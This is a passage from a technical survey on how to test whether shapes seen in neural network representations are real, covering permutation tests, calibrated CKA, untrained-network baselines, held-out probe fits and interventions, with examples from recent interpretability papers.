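3. Repeat step 2 until there are $K$ shuffled scores $s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(K)}$.
4. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}.$$

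The added 1s count the real pairing as one of the possible pairings. If the labels are unrelated, the observed score is equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ scores, so $p$ is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(K+1)$, which is 0.001 with 999 shuffles and about 0.048 with 20.

For the ring of months, we can calculate the exact $p$ from the count in the first section, without any shuffling. Only one of the $11!/2 = 19{,}958{,}400$ distinct arrangements is the calendar, so $p$ is about $5\times10^{-8}$, whereas a test with 999 shuffles would report 0.001. A slightly imperfect ring is also strong evidence. Twelve arrangements differ from the calendar by one swap of neighbouring months, so the chance of a ring at least that close to the calendar is 13 in 19,958,400, or about one in 1.5 million. Weekdays have only 360 arrangements, and eight of them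 are either in the right order or one swap of neighbouring days away from it, so the corresponding chance is 2.2%.

The correct order of the months is therefore overwhelming evidence that the labels are related to the positions on the ring. It doesn't show why the ring exists or whether the network uses it, since word vectors whose ring comes from language statistics would pass the same test.

### Choosing among 480 plots

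The count above applies to a single plot. In a model with 32 layers, the first six components give 15 pairs per layer, or 480 plots. Suppose that some coincidence has a 1% chance of appearing in any one of them. If the plots were independent, it would appear in at least one with probability $1 - 0.99^{480}$, or about 99%, and in about five on average. The chance of finding the months in perfect calendar order somewhere in the 480 plots is still only about one in 42,000. For the weekdays, the chance of a perfect order somewhere rises from 30% with the first section's 128 plots to 74% with 480.

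One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of plots. It is valid however the plots depend on each other, but it is too strict when many of them look alike, as plots of neighbouring layers often do. If all 32 layers gave the same 15 plots, the probability of the 1% coincidence turning up at least once would be 14% rather than 99%.

A better remedy is to repeat the whole search inside each permutation. The analyst shuffles the labels, applies that same shuffle to all 480 plots, scores every plot and keeps only the highest score. After $K$ shuffles, the analyst compares the highest real score with the $K$ scores kept. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the similarity between layers, so the test corrects for the number of effectively different plots rather than for all 480. Statisticians have had this procedure since the 1990s, but Gröger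 and colleagues report that studies of representational similarity had not used it.

The correction covers only the choices that the researcher includes in the loop. Someone who also tried three ways of rescaling the states, or who tried weekdays after planets and musical notes had failed, needs to include those attempts too. A second network trained from a different random start is a better check than new prompts. If a layer's average states for the seven weekdays fall in calendar order by chance, they will do so again with new sentences, because the coincidence comes from the network's weights.

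*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. It then correlated every principal component in every layer with whether the review was positive. Without any correction, some components passed the usual 5% threshold, although the network had learned nothing. The paper left out the correction on purpose and says these weak correlations probably wouldn't survive one.

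### Wide and deep networks look alike

Comparisons between two networks have a further problem, which is that similarity scores can be high when there is no relationship at all. Take two independent tables of random numbers, each with $n$ inputs and $d$ numbers per state. An entry of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $n$ products with random signs, so its square is about $n$, and there are $d^2$ entries. In $X^\top X$, the $d$ diagonal entries are each about $n$, and the others have squares of about $n$. Putting these into the formula for CKA gives

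$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{n d^2}{n^2 d + n d^2} = \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs ($n$) and 1,024 numbers per state ($d$), two sets of pure noise have a CKA of about 0.50. With 4,096 numbers per state, this baseline rises to 0.80. It is lower in real networks because a few components dominate, so the states behave like noise with a smaller $d$. Gröger and colleagues prove that the baseline grows with $d/n$ and confirm it in simulations. Wider models can therefore seem more alike only because they are wider.

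Depth inflates scores in another way. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks should match, so they compare all pairs and report the best. Two networks with 12 layers have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. The best of many chance scores rises with the number of pairs, though slowly, at most in proportion to the square root of its logarithm. Correcting each pair separately doesn't remove this inflation. Gröger and colleagues instead shuffle the inputs once for all layers, take the best pair in each permutation, and find the value $\tau$ that only 5% of these maxima exceed. Their calibrated score is

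$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.55 becomes a calibrated score of 0.50 if $\tau$ is 0.10, but only 0.10 if $\tau$ is 0.50. Identical systems still score 1. A calibrated score of 0 means the comparison found no evidence of a relationship, which is weaker than evidence that none exists.

### Which claims of convergence survive

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. Their evidence included similarity scores that were higher for more capable language models.

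Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. They conclude that most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from width and depth, although some correlation remained after calibration.

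Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, hardly changed. It takes each item's $k$ closest items in one system and computes what share of them are also among the $k$ closest in the other. With $n$ items, chance agreement is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, regardless of the networks' width. The measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore suggest that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

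You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA is global and depends on distances, while mutual nearest neighbours is local and does not. To separate the two, they added a global measure that does not depend on distances. They connected the items in each system with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins every item with the smallest total length, and counted the links that the two trees shared. After calibration, agreement on both measures was significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size.

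They then gave each shared link a weight that falls as its lengths in the two systems diverge:

$$w = \exp\left(-\,\frac{\lvert \log \tilde d_X - \log \tilde d_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tilde d_X$ and $\tilde d_Y$ are the rescaled lengths, and $\tau$ is now a tolerance rather than a threshold. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost zero at $\tau = 0.01$. Agreement at $\tau = 0.01$ fell to 5.8% of its unweighted value for neighbours and 5.5% for trees. Some fall is inevitable because the weights can only shrink as $\tau$ falls. The rise with model size also flattened, which is more informative. At the strictest setting, 89.7% of the pairs were still significant for neighbours and 40.2% for trees.

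You and colleagues conclude that the important distinction is between relationships and distances, not between local and global. Their rejection of the local-global distinction is less secure than the rest of the conclusion, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. This may largely explain why the two measures had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

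Even agreement on neighbours may reflect only coarse similarity. Among 1,024 varied images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections. Agreement between a vision model and a language model on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger collections, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. Agreement between models that work with the same kind of data persisted as the collection grew.

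An agreement of 0.008 would still easily pass a permutation test, since chance agreement for ten neighbours among 15 million items is less than one in a million. But significance is the wrong standard here, because two systems that shared only broad categories, such as cars and dogs, would also beat shuffled pairings by a wide margin. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which fits the explanation that the systems share only broad categories. A stricter test would shuffle items only within their categories, so that shuffled pairs still match in category.

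The best-supported claim is that vision and language models group things into similar broad kinds. The evidence that they match on fine distinctions or exact distances is much weaker, at least for the states that inputs produce. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares a different set of vectors. For each word, it computes the direction in a model's state that most increases the model's tendency to output that word, and for image classifiers it does the same for each class. A single rotation, fitted on a subset of the words, mostly aligned these directions across vision and language models. This is a stronger kind of match than similar broad groupings, because a rotation preserves all distances.

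### Smooth series need a different shuffle

A permutation test is valid only if every pairing is equally likely under the null model. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Data recorded over time usually violate it because measurements taken close together resemble each other.

The permutation test can fail badly on the random walks from earlier. Two independent walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions have nearly the same table of inner products, so their CKA is above 0.99. Shuffling the time points of one walk destroys its smoothness, and the average CKA falls to $2.5/(n-1)$, or 0.0025. The test therefore returns its smallest possible p-value, even though neither walk influences the other.

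Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, faced this problem with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They compared 14 networks trained on EEG with each other and with vision and language models. The data came from six people watching three hours of a television comedy, cut into windows of five to ten seconds. Instead of shuffling the windows, the researchers slid one whole series against the other and moved whatever fell off the end back to the beginning:

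$$Y^{(d)}_i = Y_{(i-d)\bmod n}.$$

This circular shift breaks the match in time but keeps each series as smooth as before, except where its old end now meets its old beginning. There are only $n-1$ possible shifts, so the researchers could try them all. With 1,080 windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1080. They applied each shift to every layer before choosing the best pair, as Gröger and colleagues do with their shuffles.

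In a comparison of 78 pairs of EEG networks from different families, all 78 pairs scored higher than the shifted data on nearest neighbours, and 75 did so on CKA. This rules out the explanation that any two smooth series would look equally alike. But both networks in each pair processed the same recording, so some similarity would be expected even without training.

The circular shifts changed the conclusion more when the researchers compared EEG networks with vision models. In one family of EEG networks, agreement with the vision model DINOv2 increased with network size, as it would if the networks were converging, but agreement with the shifted data increased at about the same rate. All but one of the comparisons in this family were still significant, so some of the match was real, but the match beyond chance didn't consistently grow with network size. Agreement apparently increased because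 the larger networks' states followed the slow changes in the recording more closely.

Circular shifts suit only a series that behaves the same way throughout, so that joining its end to its beginning does little harm. A random walk drifts away from its start, so a shifted walk has a large jump where its old end meets its old beginning. The unshifted pairing of two independent walks has no such jump and always fits best, so this test also returns its smallest p-value. Simulated random walks are a safer null model for the path of a network's weights during training. Circular shifts are useless for a ring of months, because moving every label one month along a perfect ring is the same as rotating the ring, and the scores ignore rotation.

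### Untrained networks

Shuffling inputs breaks every connection between two systems, including uninteresting ones. Two networks that receive the same sentences will usually show more similarity than shuffled data would, even if neither has learned anything, because random layers tend to keep similar inputs similar. To exclude this explanation, researchers compare trained networks with untrained ones of the same design.

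Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, measured the similarity of language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights, so training apparently made the models less alike. These scores are not calibrated, so width may have raised both, but a CKA of 0.6 between two trained models is clearly not evidence that they learned the same thing.

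Trained networks share some features that untrained ones do not. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, using 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke each model's table of similarities between images into 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for animals or for food. They then matched the dimensions one to one between each pair of models and scored how well each dimension reappeared in the other models, after subtracting the score expected from shuffled images.

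| Dimensions of | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Trained networks | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |
| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |

Untrained networks agree with each other slightly more than trained ones do, as in the study of language models. But they agree on different dimensions, hardly any of which appear in trained networks. The useful baseline is therefore the third row rather than the second. Trained networks whose dimensions were more widely shared also better predicted recordings from a region of macaque visual cortex that responds to objects, with a correlation of 0.74. For untrained networks, the correlation was only 0.06.

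Untrained networks are also a baseline for a single network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the formula for $p$ at the start of this section, with randomly initialised networks in place of shuffles. One of its experiments used linear probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 networks with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. Earlier layers may well contain the same information, since much of it can be read directly from the words. A significant result excludes only the explanation that the words and the design of the network are enough for the probe to succeed.

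Researchers can also randomise only part of a network. The same authors did this with Pythia-160M, keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the layers after them. They then predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the network's internal states for their names. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the figure was still about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did better, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. So the trained layers add geographical information, but a large part of the "map" was already in the word vectors.

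The same choice matters for the ring of months. Randomising every weight, including the word vectors, gives each month an arbitrary vector, so almost any orderly ring would beat the baseline. A null model that keeps the trained word vectors may already contain the ring that language statistics produce. A rounder or better ordered ring in the trained network would then be evidence that the later layers contribute to it.

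One untrained network is not enough for a test, because the smallest possible p-value with a single comparison is 1/2. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, used one random seed per model in a study of how states move from layer to layer. They also shuffled the category labels, which rules out luck in the grouping, and drew their plots with three projection methods, which rules out a shape that only one method produces. They changed the order of the layers too, but this rules out very little. Each layer of a transformer adds to the state it receives, so neighbouring layers are alike and almost any path becomes longer and more crooked when the layers are out of order.

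### Five null models for 141 hypotheses

Few studies show how much the choice of null model matters as clearly as Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*. Kendiukhov set up an AI system that proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about two networks trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Most of the hypotheses concerned whether the arrangement of genes in a network's states reflects known biology, for example whether a gene lies close to the genes it regulates. The study used five null models:

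| Null model | What it randomises | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shuffle | The values of each coordinate, separately, across genes | The spread of single coordinates is enough |
| Label permutation | Which pairs of genes count as regulatory | The labels match by luck |
| Rewiring | The links between neighbouring genes, keeping each gene's number of links | Some genes simply have more neighbours |
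| Matched coexpression | The labels, but only among pairs with similar coexpression and numbers of links | Genes that are active in the same cells lie close together anyway |
| Strict audit | Nothing new: a result must beat the highest threshold from all the null models | Any one of these explanations alone |

About 40 of the 141 hypotheses had results in the predicted direction. Roughly 27 of these passed the test against the main null model for their type of claim, and fewer than 15 passed the strict audit. Those that passed were concentrated in immune tissue, while results for lung tissue were fragile. One group of hypotheses showed an improvement in all 24 tests but failed against its null model in all six combinations of tissue and data split.

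A distance that follows the curved arrangement of the genes identified regulatory pairs better than straight-line distance did, by 0.017 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against the null model matched for coexpression, the advantage fell to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three tissue datasets. So at least part of the original advantage came from genes being active in the same cells, which a researcher could have found without a network.

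The contrast is most striking for loops, which are relevant to anyone who sees a ring in a plot. Kendiukhov used persistent homology, a method that measures the size of holes in a cloud of points. In lung tissue, 11 of 12 layers had significantly more loop structure than the feature shuffle. None of the 24 tests against rewired graphs was significant.

Neither result settles whether the loops are interesting. The feature shuffle destroys all correlation between coordinates, so most data with correlated coordinates will differ from it in some way. Rewiring links genes that are far apart, which can create many long loops, and the rewired graph may not correspond to any cloud of points. Real loops could therefore fail the rewiring test. Kendiukhov cautiously interprets the result as showing that the loops depend on which particular genes are neighbours.

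The strict audit also doesn't correct for the number of hypotheses. With 141 tests at the 5% level, about seven would pass by luck even if every hypothesis were false. The actual number is harder to estimate, because the AI system chose new hypotheses after seeing which earlier ones had worked on the same data. Kendiukhov repeated the tests across tissues, random seeds and separate sets of genes, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the strongest results. Publishing the failures also helps, because readers can see how many attempts produced the successes.

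## Fitted projections and tests on held-out data

PCA doesn't use the external structure, so if the months form a ring on a principal component plot, the ring comes from the states alone. For many published pictures, researchers instead fit a linear map from the network's states to the known positions of the items, such as their geographic coordinates, and plot the result. This is a linear probe with two or three outputs. It picks the projection that best matches the target, and with enough free parameters it can find a good match in any set of states.

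### Sixteen points can draw any picture

Take the class means of sixteen words in a language model whose states have 4,096 numbers. Let $X_c$ hold the centred means, one per row, and let $Y$ hold the centred target positions, with two coordinates per word. An exact fit is a matrix $W$ with

$$X_cW = Y .$$

Because $X_c$ is centred, the sixteen entries in each of its columns sum to zero. Lists of sixteen numbers that sum to zero form a 15-dimensional space. If the means are in general position, so that none of them lies in the flat space spanned by the others, the columns of $X_c$ span this space. The columns of $Y$ also sum to zero, so each is a combination of the columns of $X_c$, and some $W$ satisfies $X_cW = Y$ exactly. One solution is $W = X_c^{+}Y$, where $X_c^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X_c$.

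This argument holds for any $Y$, so the researcher can fit a projection that arranges the sixteen words exactly in the shape of a map of Europe, a dinosaur or a signature. The same is true of any $n$ points in general position in at least $n-1$ dimensions.

With fewer dimensions the fit is no longer exact, but an unrelated target still fits surprisingly well. Suppose the states span $d$ dimensions, with $d$ below $n-1$, and we shuffle the target among the items. After centring, the shuffled target points in a random direction in a space of $n-1$ dimensions, and the regression captures the part that lies in $d$ of them. On average, the share of the target's variance that it explains is

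$$\mathbb{E}\,[R^2] = \frac{d}{n-1}.$$

States of 64 numbers therefore explain about 65% of the variance in an unrelated target with 100 points, and about 6% with 1,000. With 4,096 numbers per state, reducing the figure to 10% takes almost 41,000 points.

Testing on held-out data reveals this kind of fit. For normally distributed states, the map fitted to 100 points has an average squared error on new points of 2.9 times the target's variance. Its held-out $R^2$ is therefore about $-1.9$, much worse than always guessing the mean.

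In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) predicted people's birth years from the states of Llama-2-7B, fitting on 6,400 people and testing on another 1,600. Because each state has 4,096 numbers, the fit would explain 64% of the variance among the fitted people even if the years were unrelated to the states. With the real years, it explained about 95% among the fitted people but only 62% among the held-out people. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, explained about 73% among the fitted people and 72% among the held-out people.

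### A fractal predicted in advance

A fitted plane can still be good evidence. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) had a theory that predicted exactly what the picture should look like. They trained a small transformer, whose internal states each consist of 64 numbers, to predict the next letter in strings of As, Bs and Cs. The strings came from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves among hidden states (three in this case) and emits a letter at each move.

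Someone who knows the process but sees only the letters can calculate how probable each hidden state is. The researchers call this list of probabilities the belief state. Let the row $b$ be the current belief, and let $T^{(x)}$ hold the probabilities of emitting letter $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. Seeing $x$ changes the belief to

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

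where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities sum to 1. At the start each hidden state has probability 1/3. After an A the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and if a B follows, it becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

Three probabilities that sum to 1 mark a point in a triangle. Each letter maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside itself, so the beliefs for all possible strings form a fractal of copies within copies. The network never received the hidden states or the beliefs, yet a linear map from its final states to the beliefs reproduced the fractal in detail.

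Chance can't explain this, because the network accepted up to ten letters, which allows 88,572 strings, and with that many a regression would explain less than 0.1% of the variance in an unrelated target. Shai and colleagues also fitted the map on a random 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, and the fractal remained, with a similar error. When they shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, because the best guess for an unrelated target is its average. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the network's design alone doesn't produce its details.

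No linear fit can determine whether the plane shows beliefs or only the network's predictions for the next letter, because in this process an invertible linear map turns one into the other. The researchers therefore trained a second network on a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the fitted positions followed distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than distances between next-bit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

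This second result is less secure than the fractal. The researchers had fitted the positions to the beliefs, and 36 beliefs are few enough for the exact-fit argument to matter, especially since the fit worked only after they joined the states of all layers into one long list. But the fit failed on each layer alone, even though a layer's state has 64 numbers, enough to place 36 points in general position anywhere. The regression evidently had less freedom than the number of dimensions suggests.

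### Beliefs outside the top components

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) removed the main worry about the fractal, that fitting the projection had produced it. The paper applied PCA to transformers trained on the same kind of three-letter process, and the final layer again showed a fractal that agreed with the predicted beliefs, without any fitting. PCA also showed a fractal at an intermediate step, but it looked markedly different from the beliefs. A plot therefore has to match the predicted beliefs in detail, because a network can produce a fractal that doesn't correspond to them.

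PCA works here because the network tracks only one thing. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on five independent processes at once, with each token encoding the combined output of all five. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions, so tracking the processes separately takes 10 dimensions, while a joint table of probabilities would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$. After training, 11 principal components held 95% of the variance, and a separate regression for each process recovered its belief geometry.

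A plot of the first two components can show only two of those ten dimensions. If the ten have similar variances, the first two components account for about 20% of the total variance, and they probably mix several processes. A regression onto the beliefs of one process leaves out the other eight dimensions, so it can show a shape that no plot of the top components would.

The researchers also isolated each process without using the beliefs. They varied the output of one process, kept the other four fixed and ran PCA on the resulting states. The first two components showed the expected geometry for that process. This works well for anyone who controls the inputs, because it avoids the freedom that comes with fitting a plane to the beliefs.

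*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to processes that respond to each other's outputs. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each of two processes with a held-out $R^2$ of at least 0.992. The count of dimensions is perhaps more convincing, because it involves no regression. With three, four and five processes, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance was within one of the prediction for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components.

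### What else could produce a good fit

A good held-out fit shows that the states contain the information, but training may have contributed little to it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes small transformers trained on processes with four hidden states. A probe could read beliefs about the hidden state from these transformers with a held-out $R^2$ of 0.78 to 0.93, but it did about as well on an untrained transformer. A probe that received only the last four tokens did as well or better. Beliefs in these processes depend mostly on recent tokens, and even layers with random weights pass on information about those tokens. The gradual emergence of the fractal during training in the 2024 experiment is therefore an important control.

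In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs in six openly available language models that had not been trained on these processes. They gave each model 20,000 tokens from one process and fitted the beliefs at 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, has states of 4,096 numbers, so any target could be fitted perfectly at those 1,000 positions, and only the score on the other 4,000 matters. Across the models and 40 processes, the best layer reached a held-out $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, while shuffled beliefs scored very low.

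The researchers then compared beliefs with simpler quantities. For two of the four families of processes, the states predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did, so the states contain more than those probabilities. The evidence about short histories is more mixed, because beliefs were still surprisingly easy to read when each token depended on at most the one before it, though usually less so than in text from the full process. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that beliefs were almost perfectly decodable, but so were simple statistics about pairs of neighbouring tokens. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the models may represent some other feature from which beliefs happen to be decodable.

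A regression can also draw the right picture and still give a misleading answer about where it lies. For principal component $i$ with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, ordinary least squares gives the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\rho_i\,\sigma_f}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the component's correlation with the target and $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. The component adds $\rho_i^2$ to the $R^2$. Two components with equal correlations therefore contribute equally to the picture, but if one has a thousandth of the other's spread, it gets a thousand times the weight.

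Emneby and colleagues found an extreme case in the network that Shai, Marzen and colleagues had trained on the three-letter process. A single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ had 91.5% of the squared weight in the least-squares fit. Least squares had about a tenth of the error of ridge regression on held-out strings, but interventions showed that the network hardly uses the least-squares plane, so the held-out test didn't reveal the problem. Ridge regression, which suppresses directions with tiny variance, produced a visibly distorted but still recognisable picture of the triangle, so the overall shape doesn't depend on those directions.

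### Shuffled word features

Psychologists have compiled lists of features that people associate with words, for example that a raven is a bird. Researchers often predict these features from word vectors, and take a good prediction as evidence that the vectors contain them. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Prediction is not Explanation*, using BERT's input vectors and three of these lists. They used ten-fold cross-validation, repeated the procedure with shuffled features, and predicted each list from itself to find the highest score the method could reach.

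| List | Real features | Shuffled features | List predicted from itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae, 541 nouns (F1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan, 4,436 words (F1) | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Binder, 534 words (rank correlation) | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted features that are correct with the share of correct features that the method finds. The highest possible score is low partly because 67% of the McRae features belong to only one noun. When cross-validation holds out that noun, the remaining data contain no example of the feature.

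In the numbers above, which come from a table in *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), the shuffled scores are only 33% to 41% of the real ones. This doesn't support the paper's description of the two as nearly the same. The numbers do show that zero is the wrong baseline, because shuffled features also reach a rank correlation of 0.30, which might look like modest evidence of meaning.

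Two other altered lists came much closer to the real scores. In one, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each noun's categories with random ones, so a raven might be listed as a fruit, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. But nouns have about 13 features on average, only a few of which are categories, so the overall score couldn't fall far. Scoring the categories separately would be a better test.

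In the other altered list, they replaced each Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the feature. The mapping scored 0.71 on these differences and 0.74 on the real ratings. They attribute the high score to the many ties in such a ranking. Another reason may be that a long feature name ranks high for almost every word, so a prediction that ignores the word would also do well. A useful baseline would therefore predict the same average profile for every word. Both altered lists did much worse on a test of whether each word kept its ten nearest neighbours. The real ratings scored 0.56, the length differences 0.30 and the shuffled features 0.19.

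### Hold out whole items, and sometimes whole regions

Held-out data are a weak test if they contain the same items as the training data. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 sentences for each weekday and randomly holds out a fifth of the 7,000 states. Write each state as $m_c + e$, where $m_c$ is the mean for weekday $c$ and $e$ is the variation between sentences. For any arrangement of seven points, some $W$ sends the seven means exactly onto it. A held-out Tuesday then lands on Tuesday's point, with an error of $W^\top e$. If the sentences for each day are similar enough, the held-out $R^2$ is close to 1 for the calendar ring, an alphabetical ring and every other arrangement, so the test shows only that the states identify the weekday.

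The remedy is to leave out every Tuesday, as with December in the first section. For least squares and ridge regression alike, the predicted position of a new state has the form

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\,y_i ,$$

where $y_i$ are the target positions of the training items. The weights $w_i$ depend on the states but not on the picture. If Tuesday's state is most similar to Monday's and Wednesday's, the prediction will usually fall near those two in any picture, and only some pictures put Tuesday there. Repeating this for each weekday gives seven tests, and a permutation test should then shuffle whole weekdays rather than sentences.

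Even when whole items are held out, they can be too easy to predict if their neighbours stay in the training data. If a researcher leaves out step $t$ of the random walk from earlier, and $s$ and $u$ are the nearest training steps on either side, the best estimate of $x_t$ from the other states is the point $(t-s)/(u-s)$ of the way from $x_s$ to $x_u$. The smallest map that fits the training steps exactly will therefore place $t$ on a straight line between its neighbours in the target picture. With a random split, any smooth drawing passes this test, even if it is unrelated to the walk. If the researcher leaves out the last fifth of the walk instead, the map puts that whole stretch at about the last training position, and the drawing fails the test.

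Holding out a whole country is a better test of a map of places than holding out scattered towns. For the belief fractal, one could hold out all strings that end in A, which fill one of its three main parts. Balcells and colleagues repeated their tests with continuous stretches of text and with entirely new sequences, and got similar results except for some settings of one family of processes. A failure on a whole region is harder to interpret than a success, because a real arrangement may be curved and so may not extend in a straight line beyond the training data.

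### A helix against nine principal components

Another way to limit the freedom of a fit is to state the shape as a formula and compare it with PCA, using the same number of dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did this for the numbers 0 to 99 in three language models. They proposed that the state for the number $a$ is approximately $C\,B(a)^\top$, where $C$ is a fitted matrix and

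$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big].$$

With one period this is an ordinary helix, a circle that advances along a line. The researchers used up to four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100), which gives $2k+1 = 9$ functions, and compared the result with the first nine principal components.

PCA is a strong baseline because, on the data it is computed from, it has the smallest squared error of any nine-dimensional approximation. The helix therefore can't reproduce the states more accurately. If it is better at preserving the answer to a sum, it must keep more of what matters for that sum. To measure this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the network's own state with the fitted one and recorded how much the score of the right answer rose. The table gives the results at the best layer of one model, GPT-J.

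| Task | Original state | Nine components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| Is $a$ odd or even? | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| $a / 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $1.5 \times a$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix did better on the first three tasks and worse on the others, so the states probably contain structure that the formula does not capture. A polynomial with nine powers of $a$ reached only 3.09 on addition, so not just any smooth curve with nine functions would work.

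By chance, the helix would explain little of the variance in the states. Only eight of its nine functions vary, since $\sin \pi a$ is zero for every whole number, and with the numbers in random order those eight would explain on average 8/99, or about 8%, of the variance. When the researchers shuffled the numbers, the fitted helix no longer helped the network find the answer. With the numbers in order, the helix still did better than PCA when they fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest.

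They also fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to all numbers except those ending in 3, then projected the missing ones. These landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. But each missing number had close neighbours in the fit, so many smooth curves would pass this test. Leaving out the numbers from 60 to 69 would be a stricter test of the shorter periods, because the pattern in the other decades would help predict their positions on a helix with a period of 10, but not on a curve that is only smooth.

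## Interventions: does the network use the shape in the plot?

A good held-out fit shows that a network's states contain a shape, but not that the output depends on it. To test whether it does, researchers change the states and measure how the output changes. They can switch off part of the network or delete some directions from its states (ablation), replace a state with one from a different input (activation patching), or add a chosen vector to it (steering). Researchers have used all of these in a dispute about a plot of sixteen words, which is a useful example because we can calculate what the rival explanations predict.

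### Sixteen words on a grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues placed sixteen unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4×4 grid. They generated a list of words by a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a word directly above, below or beside the current one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the list but not the grid. As the list grew longer, the model assigned more probability to the current word's neighbors on the grid. The class means of the sixteen words also changed, and in a late layer their first two principal components showed the grid.

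Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its states to match the graph, and that this allows it to predict the next word. To measure the reorganisation they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 ,$$

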